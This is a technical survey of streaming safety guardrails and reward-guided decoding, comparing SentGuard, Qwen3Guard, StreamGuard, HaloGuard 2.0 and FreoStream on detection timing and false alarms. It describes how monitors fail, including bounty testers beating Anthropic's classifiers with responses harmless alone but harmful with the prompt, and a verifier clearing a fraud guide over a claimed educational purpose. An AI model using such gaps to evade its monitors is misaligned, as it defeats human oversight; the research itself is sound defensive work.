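This problem doesn't show up in many test sets because their harmful responses are harmful from the beginning. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) examined the 813 responses on which the Qwen Team had measured the timing of its token-level guardrail, Qwen3Guard-Stream. In 91% of them, people had marked the first sentence as unsafe. A guardrail that flagged the first token of every response would therefore have placed its flag in the first unsafe sentence 91% of the time, compared with 86% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

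A guardrail can also score well on early detection by judging the prompt rather than the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of their guardrail flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, as a guardrail that judged the responses would sometimes have done by mistake. Measuring detection within k sentences cannot reveal this problem, so interpreting the result also requires the false-positive rate on safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts.

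### SentGuard's results

On average across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, or about 20 tokens. It flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. The table compares it with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. WildGuardTest contains ordinary and adversarial conversations. BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF consist of questions and answers.

| Test set | Guardrail | Detected within two sentences | Mean first detection sentence | Safe responses flagged |
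|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SentGuard | 83.50% | 1.98 | 7.92% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 76.63% | 2.48 | 10.79% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 79.80% | 2.19 | 13.98% |
| Safe-RLHF | SentGuard | 98.34% | 1.08 | 15.20% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 91.99% | 1.51 | 15.34% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 94.98% | 1.25 | 20.20% |
| XSTest | SentGuard | 92.31% | 1.29 | 4.62% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.74% | 2.14 | 3.80% |
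| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 91.03% | 1.78 | 5.16% |
| WildGuardTest | SentGuard | 88.73% | 2.58 | 4.49% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 52.82% | 13.18 | 4.00% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 71.48% | 8.25 | 7.93% |
| StreamSafe | SentGuard | 89.75% | 1.68 | about 4.8% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 36.94% | 3.76 | 12.59% |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 52.03% | 2.83 | 45.39% |

The 4.8% follows from SentGuard's average and its other four rates.

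SentGuard detected more unsafe responses within two sentences on every set. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised slightly fewer false alarms on XSTest and WildGuardTest. On XSTest, it flagged 14 of the 368 safe responses (3.80%), while SentGuard flagged 17 (4.62%). On WildGuardTest, the gap was about seven responses in 1,400, but SentGuard's detection rate was 36 percentage points higher and its first flag came, on average, more than ten chunks earlier.

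A guardrail built for finished responses can raise many false alarms when it judges unfinished ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen detected harm earlier than Qwen3Guard-Stream on all five sets, but it also raised more false alarms on all five. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard each flagged 45% of the safe responses at some prefix. This is probably because of the reasoning text, where a model may discuss a harmful request at length before it declines. A guardrail that treats this discussion as a finished answer may well flag it. SentGuard was trained on such prefixes, using data built in the same way as the test data.

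StreamSafe also accounts for SentGuard's lead on finished responses. SentGuard's average F1 there is 88.7, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 88.3 for WildGuard. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's average falls to 86.2, behind Qwen3Guard-Gen at 86.8 and WildGuard at 86.5. Training on prefixes reduced its accuracy on complete text only slightly, but did not make it a better judge of such text.

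### Is it the sentence or the training data?

Yu and colleagues attribute SentGuard's advantage to checking at each sentence, which carries more meaning than a token and arrives sooner than a full response. Their main comparison cannot establish this because it runs every guardrail on the same sentence prefixes. It measures how well each guardrail judges those prefixes, but doesn't test whether a given guardrail would do better with checks at sentences or at tokens.

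Another of their experiments points to the training data. They trained a version of SentGuard on complete conversations only and ran it on the same sentence schedule:

| Test set | Training data | Detected at first sentence | Within two | Within four | Mean first detection sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Complete only | 53.87% | 61.27% | 70.77% | 8.87 |
| | Complete and prefixes | 83.45% | 88.73% | 92.61% | 2.58 |
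| StreamSafe | Complete only | 49.90% | 66.92% | 91.30% | 2.15 |
| | Complete and prefixes | 54.55% | 89.75% | 96.32% | 1.68 |

When trained only on complete conversations, SentGuard caught 61.27% of WildGuardTest's unsafe responses within two sentences, about ten points below Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard, neither of which was designed for prefixes. Checking each sentence therefore gave SentGuard no advantage until its training data included prefixes. Model size seems to matter much less than the training data. When Yu and colleagues repeated the full training with four Qwen models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, detection within two sentences on StreamSafe stayed between 89.56% and 89.75%.

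They argue that training on prefixes did more than lower the guardrail's threshold for flagging text, because the gains persist at later sentences. But a lower threshold could also raise detection at every sentence, and they give no false-positive rate for the version trained without prefixes. The fully trained version flags only 4.49% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest, which makes a lower threshold less likely to be the whole explanation.

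The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers need to be trained on prefixes. Mishra and colleagues trained their five classifiers on complete responses and tested them on responses cut off at 10%, 20% and so on. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC was 0.78 at that point and 0.885 at the end. But the classifier that Li, Sheng and colleagues trained on complete responses stopped many more harmless responses when it had to judge every prefix.

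These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks responses at one chosen cut-off, regardless of the threshold needed there. A live guardrail applies its threshold at every check, and one false alarm is enough to stop a safe response. Mishra and colleagues' result shows that the early text contains most of the evidence, but they did not run their classifiers as a live monitor. A guardrail may still need training on prefixes to use that evidence without stopping safe responses.

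None of these experiments isolates the effect of the checking unit. To do that, a test would train one model on one set of labelled prefixes, fix the share of safe responses it may flag, and vary only whether it checks each sentence or the finished response. Until someone runs that test, a developer whose guardrail performs badly on unfinished text has better reason to add prefixes to its training data than to change the checking unit.

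### What Qwen3Guard loses at token level

The two versions of Qwen3Guard are useful to compare because they come from the same developers and family of base models. The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model of each version in strict mode. "Think" is the Qwen Team's own test set of reasoning traces and responses.

| Test set | Finished response (Gen) | Every token (Stream) | Difference |
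|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 85.0 | −2.2 |
| Safe-RLHF | 70.5 | 64.6 | −5.9 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.9 | −0.7 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 87.5 | −4.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 | −3.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.0 | −1.9 |
| Think | 84.0 | 83.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.9 | −2.7 |

These scores come from the Qwen Team's own tests and are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, who report an F1 of 93.2 for Qwen3Guard-Gen on Safe-RLHF. When the Qwen Team takes the better of the two modes on each set, the average score falls by 2.8 points for the smallest version (82.0 to 79.2), 1.9 for the middle one (83.7 to 81.8) and 2.8 for the largest (83.9 to 81.1). On reasoning text, the middle version's score rises from 84.0 to 85.4 in strict mode.

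The Qwen Team attributes the loss to missing context. Qwen3Guard-Gen processes the full response before classifying it, while Qwen3Guard-Stream must decide earlier and under tight time limits. Some of the loss may have other causes. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on labels that the Qwen Team estimated from sampled continuations, and it uses a classification layer instead of generating a written verdict. Its decision rule also matters, because two flagged tokens in a row permanently flag the response, even if the rest makes clear that it is harmless.

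Other token-level guardrails have narrowed the gap. Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard, which forecasts how a response is likely to continue, averages 81.9 on the six public sets in the table, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 83.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. HaloGuard 2.0 matches Qwen3Guard-Gen's average with a tenth of the parameters, although its developers used those sets in tuning it. It leads Qwen3Guard-Gen by 11 points on Safe-RLHF but trails it by about 7 on both XSTest and WildGuardTest. It is therefore reasonable to expect a token-level version of an existing guardrail to lose two or three points, but better training data can offset that loss on average.

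### When to wait for the end

Some judgements depend on what a response leaves out. Advice about a medicine may be dangerous because it never mentions an interaction with another drug. A check partway through the response cannot establish that omission, because the warning could still come in the next sentence. Similarly, an account of a public event that looks one-sided at that point may still present the other side later.

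Sometimes the ending makes the text harmless. A response may set out a false rumour in detail and then refute it, or a reasoning trace may consider a dangerous request before rejecting it. A response may also begin with a refusal and then explain the procedure anyway. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen both report whether a response as a whole is a refusal, which cannot be settled until the last sentence.

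Some harms build up over several sentences. For example, a name in one paragraph and a diagnosis in another may together expose a patient's medical history. A guardrail that rereads the earlier text can detect the combination when the diagnosis appears and prevent the disclosure by withholding that sentence. Copying is harder to stop this way. A short quotation from a novel may be acceptable even if a whole chapter is not, but by the time the excerpt is clearly too long, the user already has most of it.

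A sentence-level guardrail also checks the whole response at its last check, but by then the system has released everything except the final chunk, so a correct verdict comes too late to protect the user. An operator who needs the check to use the full context has to withhold the whole response until the check is complete.

Holding back a response until all of it has been checked does little harm when nobody is watching the model write. Lenin and colleagues give batch auditing as an example, and reports produced overnight and emails waiting for approval are others. Waiting is also sensible when another program will act on the output, since a command that has already run may be impossible to undo. It suits short answers too, because the delay is brief and an early check would have little text to judge. A guardrail can also read all of the reasoning that the user never sees before any of the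 answer is released, though this delays the answer.

In a live chat with long answers, an operator can check each sentence as it appears and run a second guardrail on the complete response. If the second guardrail flags a response the user has already read, the operator can still send the conversation to a human reviewer, or remove the response from the history so that the model does not build on it in its next answer.

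## How much context the overseer needs

The checking unit determines when an overseer checks a response, but not how much text it reads. HaloGuard 2.0 checks after every token and reads the prompt and the whole prefix each time. The output classifier in Anthropic's first system also checked after every token but read only the prefix. An operator can therefore give a guardrail more context without making it check less often. The exception is text the model has not yet written, which a guardrail can only estimate.

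A guardrail that can read the prefix may still use it poorly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) placed one decisive phrase at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. The F1 of several guardrails fell sharply when the phrase came early in a long text. A guardrail may also be unable to read a very long response all at once. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window of text at the start and another at the end, so that it checks both ends for harm. When it scores the second window, it can't connect a sentence with anything before that window.

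### Reading the response together with its prompt

Lenin and colleagues point out that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. Anthropic's first system had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the response. Some attackers got past it with responses that looked innocent on their own and were harmful only in combination with the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, attributes part of the system's weakness to this separation.

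Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then reads the output in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the prompt and the earlier output. The existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, worked in this role without special training. Cunningham and colleagues also expected the exchange classifier to catch harmful requests that are hard to recognise in the prompt but become clear once the model starts to answer.

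To compare the two systems, they offered outside testers rewards for finding a strategy to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
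|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | About 19 | About 9 |
| Strategies that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a strategy | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that reads the output | A model smaller than Haiku | Claude Haiku 3.5 |

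The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query but used about 50% more computation. It also refused fewer requests in production (0.038% compared with 0.073%), so the added protection did not come from refusing more often.

However, the two systems differed in more than context. They guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work on Anthropic's classifiers found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The classifier changed too, and some of the improvement may come from reading the output with a larger model. The counts are also small, so the difference could be due to chance. If both systems had been equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

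Later tests also suggest that reading the prompt and response together helps. Of two subsequent Anthropic systems that did this, one had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and the other had one in 198,000. But Cunningham and colleagues had replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and updated the classifiers between the tests, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from the prompt.

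### Judging the prompt instead of the response

A guardrail that reads the prompt may come to rely on it too much, as the first-phase version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. Each of Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs contains a harmful and a safe response to the same prompt, and this version flagged only the harmful one in 13.9% of pairs. A guardrail that judged the prompt alone would treat both responses alike and score 0%.

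The scores at the first token showed the same pattern. In an intermediate version, they averaged 0.59 for safe responses that the guardrail would wrongly flag and 0.24 for safe responses that it would pass. One token of a response contains almost no evidence, so the difference must come from the prompt.

The cause was the first phase's training data, in which almost every unsafe response was harmful from the first token, so the guardrail could classify a response from the prompt alone.

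In practice, this shortcut blocks many harmless answers. Mishra and colleagues compared the labels of prompts with the labels of the responses to them and found that the two agreed in only 50.46% of 41,944 cases. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe. Part of the mismatch arises because some of their sources label attempts to override a model's instructions as malicious, and such attempts need not ask for anything harmful. When four of their fine-tuned classifiers were given only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. When the classifiers were also given the response, 36% to 42% of the flagged exchanges were safe. A classifier trained specifically on prompts might do better, but Mishra and colleagues did not train one.

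Lek and colleagues ran the reverse of the matched-pair test. In 250 pairs, they kept a safe response fixed and changed the prompt from safe to unsafe. The share of unsafe verdicts should have stayed the same, but it rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 20.8 for Llama Guard 3. These guardrails read complete responses, so waiting for the last token does not remove the problem.

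Their own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, approaches the decision from the other side. Most guardrails predict a verdict from the text. LLaDA-Guard measures how well each possible verdict explains the text of the response:

s = log p(response | prompt, "unsafe") − log p(response | prompt, "safe")

The model hides some of the response's tokens and tries to restore them, once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe". If it restores them better under "unsafe", the score s is above 0 and the guardrail flags the response. The model sees the prompt both times, so a suspicious prompt does not count as evidence by itself. In the test with fixed responses, LLaDA-Guard's unsafe verdicts rose by 6 points.

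Separate instructions for judging prompts and responses also help. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma both have them, and NemoGuard's score changed by 0.4 points while ShieldGemma's did not change. ShieldGemma's result is weaker evidence, because a guardrail that rarely flags anything would also show little change. Its three sizes had F1 scores of only 25 to 69 on BeaverTails, compared with 77 for NemoGuard.

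### Correcting the shortcut with paired responses

Lenin and colleagues designed the paired responses in HaloGuard 2.0's second training phase to remove this shortcut. Each safe response had an unsafe counterpart for the same prompt, so the prompt could no longer predict the label.

Training on matched pairs can replace one shortcut with another. In an early version of this data, different language models wrote the two responses in each pair. Training on them raised the score on matched pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guardrail had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. They then required the same model to write both responses. Matched pairs can reveal a guardrail that judges the prompt, but a high score is convincing only if the two responses differ only in harm. The test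 also favours guardrails trained on the second-phase data, because its 332 pairs came from the same process as that data.

Results on the public test sets also support the correction. After the second phase, F1 rose most on XSTest (68.0 to 85.4) and WildGuardTest (58.9 to 71.9), where many responses are safe answers to prompts that sound harmful. The share of safe responses that HaloGuard 2.0 flagged fell from 14.1% to 5.4% on XSTest and from 14.1% to 4.9% on WildGuardTest. On WildGuardTest it still missed 30.1% of the harmful responses, slightly more than before.

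The second-phase model's scores were too close together for any single threshold to separate safe from unsafe well. Averaging its weights with those of the first-phase model spread the scores out again but brought back some of the reliance on the prompt. An operator whose users often ask about sensitive subjects should therefore test the final model on matched pairs, even if an earlier version passed.

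### Detecting harm and forecasting it

A guardrail that checks unfinished text can try to detect harm already in the text or predict harm likely to follow. Qwen3Guard-Stream detects existing harm, because its onset labels require that a prefix is already unsafe and that it usually leads to harm.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built at the company SB Intuitions, forecasts. It omits the second condition and uses the average harm of the continuations as the training target:

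v̂ₜ = (1/M) · Σₘ O(prompt, first t tokens + continuation m),  summed over m = 1, …, M

Here O is the score, from 0 to 1, that a guardrail for complete responses gives the finished text. For each selected prefix, Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 continuations, four each from two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. At the last token, the target is the actual label of the response. StreamGuard learns to predict these targets from the prompt and prefix, so it doesn't need to generate continuations in live use. If O measured quality instead of harm, the same average could guide generation.

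The table applies both methods to invented prefixes. For simplicity, each continuation counts as either harmful or harmless.

| Prefix | Harmful continuations out of 16 | Harmful as it stands? | Detection label | Forecast target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general opening, such as "There are several" | 4 | No | Safe | 0.25 |
| An announcement that a dangerous procedure follows | 15 | No | Safe | 0.94 |
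| The first step of the procedure | 16 | Yes | Unsafe | 1.00 |
| A dangerous claim that most continuations correct | 6 | Yes | Safe | 0.38 |

The methods differ most on the second row, where forecasting lets the guardrail stop the response before the user reads any of the procedure. The first row shows the advantage of forecasting over copying the final label onto every token. If a response ends harmfully, copying would give "There are several" a target of 1, although most responses that begin this way are harmless.

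Forecast targets are also easier to reuse, because they attach to stretches of text rather than to a particular model's tokens. Kavumba and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on targets prepared for Llama, which tokenizes text differently. The Gemma model reached an average F1 of 81.3 on six sets of responses, close to the 81.9 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

On the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses, the Llama version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% altogether, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On XSTest, the two flagged almost the same share of safe responses, 4.5% and 4.6%. Forecasting therefore performed at least as well as detection in these tests. But forecasting may not have caused the lead, because the two guardrails also differ in their underlying models and training data. The tests also count flags that come too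 early as on time, which favours forecasting.

### Blocking text that would have stayed safe

The main objection to forecasting is that a guardrail can stop a response that would never have become harmful. Lenin and colleagues list this as an error specific to checks on unfinished text. Better training can't remove it entirely. Even if a forecast of a 0.75 chance of harm is exactly right, and the system blocks everything above 0.5, one in four of the responses it stops at that score would have ended safely.

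How often this happens depends partly on how the developers combine the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues trained versions of StreamGuard on the highest, the average and the lowest harm score among them:

| Training target | Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | Safe XSTest responses flagged | Average F1 on six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
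| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

When the target for a prefix is the highest score among its continuations, a single harmful continuation is enough to make the target high. This catches more harm in time than using the average score, but it flags 1.5 times as many safe responses.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. With Llama 3 8B alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses in time and 5.2% of the safe ones on XSTest. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. An operator's own model may behave differently from both. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts led at least one of seven models to respond harmfully, and 159 of those did so with only one model. Another 43 led all three Gemma models, but no Llama or Qwen model, to respond harmfully. A forecast based on Llama and Qwen continuations could be too low for a Gemma model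 on such prompts, and too high for a model that usually refuses. Sampling the continuations from the protected model would reduce this error, but the guardrail would then fit other models less well.

A forecast made in the first few tokens depends almost entirely on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt receive the same score until their wording differs, so a block before that point stops the safe response along with the harmful one. StreamGuard's low false-alarm rate on XSTest is only partly reassuring, because the prompts there merely sound harmful. Matched pairs, each with a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt, would be a harder test because those prompts can lead to harmful answers.

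### Reasoning about the rest of the response

*FreoStream* predicts upcoming text only to review a flag. A fast guardrail checks each token. If it flags one, a second model, the verifier, summarises what will probably come next, then reasons over the prefix and the summary to reach its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the paper's example, a token-level guardrail stops at "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. The verifier can identify the text's purpose and let it continue.

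Both models start from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters. To train the verifier, the developers collected responses that a larger version had flagged and cut each one off just before the flag. GPT-4o predicted what would follow, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the predictions with the real continuations so that the developers could discard the poor ones. GPT-4o then wrote reasoning that led to the known label. The developers also retrained the fast guardrail. They tested the system on responses by GPT-4o, with GPT-5 as the judge:

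| Version | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 28.37% | 17.18% |
| Complete system | 7.20% | 12.51% |
| Without the verifier | 28.71% | 12.03% |
| Without retraining the fast guardrail | 7.11% | 17.10% |

The verifier accounts for almost all of the fall in refusals. It can cancel a block but never add one, so some loss of protection is expected. Here, refusals fell by 21.5 points and successful attacks rose by only 0.5 points. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, the verifier lowered refusals from 20.87% to 9.37% and left the rate of successful attacks almost unchanged.

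It is less clear that predicting the future produces this gain. Qwen3Guard-Gen, at the same size, read the complete GPT-4o responses and still refused 17.09% of the harmless requests. A prediction can't contain more information about a response than the response itself, so the verifier's advantage over Qwen3Guard-Gen must come from its reasoning or its training. The verifier's training data included 2,489 examples from the same collection as one of the four refusal tests, although refusals also fell on the other three. Removing the verifier removes both the prediction and the reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Testing a verifier that reasons about the prefix without predicting anything would show what the prediction adds.

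The formula for retraining the fast guardrail raises a similar question. The developers wanted to transfer what the reasoning examples teach about safety while leaving out the rest. They computed one gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's weights) from the reasoning examples, gᵣ, and another from ordinary token labels, gₛ. They then kept only the part of gᵣ that lies along gₛ:

update = gₛ + λ · c · gₛ = (1 + λc) · gₛ,  where c = (gᵣ · gₛ) / ‖gₛ‖²

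The reasoning examples therefore change the size of each update but leave it on the same line as gₛ. Much of the improvement against attacks may come from more training on token labels.

A verifier can also cancel a flag for a bad reason. In the paper's case study, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud and says it is for educational purposes. The fast guardrail flags the answer, and the verifier clears it because of the stated purpose. People who want to commit fraud can state the same purpose, so whether the verifier was right depends on how usable the steps were.

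The model continues to write while the verifier reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the operator holds back the text after a flag, the user may read the harmful passage before the second verdict arrives.

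## Steering generation with scores on tokens, blocks or whole responses

A guardrail can use a forecast of harm to decide whether a response may continue. A system can also use a forecast of quality to favour wordings that are likely to lead to a good response, while leaving the language model unchanged. It can do this at every token, after each block of tokens or only among complete responses.

### One score, three units

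Steering relies on the value function, the final reward to expect from a given prefix:

V(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = E[ r(x, full response) ],  if the original model writes the rest

Here r is the reward for the complete response, so V equals r at the last token. Developers train a prefix scorer to estimate V. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed how one prefix scorer can steer generation by token or by block. Many later methods build on this work, which dates from 2023.

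Token by token, the system multiplies the probability of each possible next token z by a factor that grows with its score:

p′(z) ∝ p(z | x, prefix) · exp(λ · V(x, prefix, z))

The setting λ controls the strength of the steering, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a user wants a kind comment on a friend's baking, and the model has written "Your cake was". With λ = 2 and three possible next tokens, the invented scores below make "lovely" the most likely.

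| Next token | Original probability | Prefix score | Probability × exp(2 × score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| lovely | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| burnt | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Block by block, the model samples K continuations of M tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

z* = the continuation zₖ with the largest V(x, prefix, zₖ),  k = 1, …, K

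With K = 3 and M = 4, the candidates might be "lovely with the tea" (0.7), "dry but nicely decorated" (0.4) and "burnt around the edges" (0.1). The system keeps "lovely with the tea", and the model samples three new continuations from there.

If the block length M is the length of the whole response, blockwise selection becomes best-of-N. For example, the model writes three complete replies with rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. This requires no prefix scorer, because the reward model scores only finished text.

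### Reward gained and drift from the original model

Strong steering can produce text that scores well but is worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. Developers therefore track how far the steered model p′ drifts from the original model p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift = E[ log p′(y | x) − log p(y | x) ],  averaged over the steered model's responses

For best-of-N, the drift is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For blockwise selection with K candidates per block, the limit is ln K − (K − 1)/K multiplied by the number of blocks. Choosing among 50 complete responses gives a limit of 2.93. Choosing among six candidates for each of three blocks gives 3 × 0.96 = 2.88, almost the same with far fewer samples. Best-of-N needs a good beginning, middle and end in the same sample, whereas blockwise selection can choose each in turn.

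Mudgal and colleagues saw this saving when they rewarded a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing longer replies. Blockwise selection with six candidates per block (K = 6) reached about the same length and drift as choosing the best of 50 whole replies. Tokenwise steering lengthened replies less for the same drift, but still outperformed models fine-tuned to write longer replies.

The results were less favourable when the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness. Tokenwise steering improved little on the fine-tuned models. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially but did not match best-of-N, either here or on summaries. Larger blocks generally gave a better balance of reward and drift, up to 32 tokens, the longest block tested.

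Mudgal and colleagues used the upper limits as the drift of blockwise selection and best-of-N. The true drift may be smaller, so this choice does not explain why the two methods did better than tokenwise steering. Their lead does not contradict the proof that the tokenwise formula gives the best trade-off between value and drift at each token, because the proof assumes an exact value function and the experiments measured drift over the whole response.

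The prefix scorers were far from exact. When asked which of two complete replies people had preferred, they were right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their training signal. The training method mattered too. One scorer, based on an earlier method called FUDGE, learned to predict the final reward of a sampled response from each of its prefixes. Another, CD-Q, learned from its own average over the possible next tokens:

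target = Σ p(z | x, prefix) · V(x, prefix, z),  summed over every token z

Its target at the last token was the actual reward. The FUDGE scorer's predictions were much noisier on the length task, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why it did poorly at selecting blocks.

### What a reward model knows about a prefix

ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text at every token, instead of using a prefix scorer. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reward model's training doesn't guarantee sensible scores for that text. The usual loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two complete responses, so the scores of prefixes can take any value.

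For example, a reward model could give every unfinished text a score of 0 and every finished text the correct score. It would be perfect for best-of-N. But in tokenwise steering, it would multiply every candidate's probability by the same factor until the last token, so almost the whole response would be unsteered.

The theorem describes what training permits, which may be worse than what it usually produces. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) used a general-purpose preference model to score partial responses to 50 prompts. The correlation between these partial scores and the final score rose steadily from block to block. A reward model can evidently apply some of what it learned from finished text to partial text, but its scores are least reliable at the beginning of a response.

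Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes directly. They cut both responses in each pair after i tokens, assume that the preferred response also has the better prefix, and apply the usual loss to the two prefixes:

lossᵢ = −log σ( r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected) )

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, applying σ to the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response with one prefix beats a response with the other.

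The assumption seems to hold on average, though it can fail for an individual pair, since a preferred response may begin badly and recover. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested it by cutting pairs of responses at various points and sampling new endings. The paper reports that prefixes of preferred responses led to better endings from very early on, and that the gap grew as the prefixes got longer. As a safeguard, *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) filters the prefix pairs with a reward model trained on full responses.

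The table gives average rewards over 100 prompts in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. The standard errors are about 0.2 for summaries and dialogue and 0.1 for general instructions.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Tokenwise, reward model trained on full responses (ARGS) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Tokenwise, reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
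| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, but the gain in dialogue was well within the margin of error. ARGS improved on unsteered text in all three tasks, so its prefix scores were not arbitrary in practice. Best-of-10 was far ahead on dialogue and general instructions, and GPT-4, as a judge, also preferred its responses on both tasks.

Even with good prefix scores, tokenwise sampling doesn't reproduce the distribution that fine-tuning with the same reward aims for. Sampling tokens exactly from that distribution would require summing over every possible ending, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues show that their sampler instead follows a ratio of two fine-tuned models, one for prefixes of i tokens and one for prefixes of i − 1 tokens. They accept this mismatch to keep the method workable.

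### GenARM: a reward for each next token

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, change the form of the reward model so that it produces token scores by design. Their reward model is itself a language model, πᵣ, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log πᵣ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

They train it on ordinary pairs of complete responses with the usual loss. To steer, the system multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities:

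p′(z) ∝ p(z | x, prefix) · πᵣ(z | x, prefix)^(1/β)

A smaller β gives the reward model more influence. If πᵣ assigns 0.2 to "dry", 0.7 to "lovely" and 0.1 to "burnt", then with β = 1 the products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01. After rescaling, "lovely" has a probability of 0.62.

This form limits the freedom that causes the problem in Rashid and colleagues' theorem. The probabilities in πᵣ must sum to 1 at every position, so the scores of all complete responses together determine the score of every next token. Xu and colleagues also prove that the form can represent any preferences, because subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt can turn any reward function into a log-probability without changing any comparison between responses. However, the proof concerns complete responses, and rescaling the probabilities separately at each token, as the sampler does, may not give the same distribution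 over complete responses.

In a test on 300 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM beat ARGS in 65% of comparisons and lost 26%. It performed about as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on preference pairs, winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also steer a 70-billion-parameter model, recovering more than 70% of the improvement that DPO brought to the larger model. Xu and colleagues noticed that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer, which fits the concern about its prefix scores.

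GenARM also beat best-of-16 at every model size, whereas Rashid and colleagues' method lost to best-of-10 on two of three tasks. The studies used different models, prompts and reward models, so they don't establish which unit is better, but they show that tokenwise steering can compete with best-of-N when its scores are good enough.

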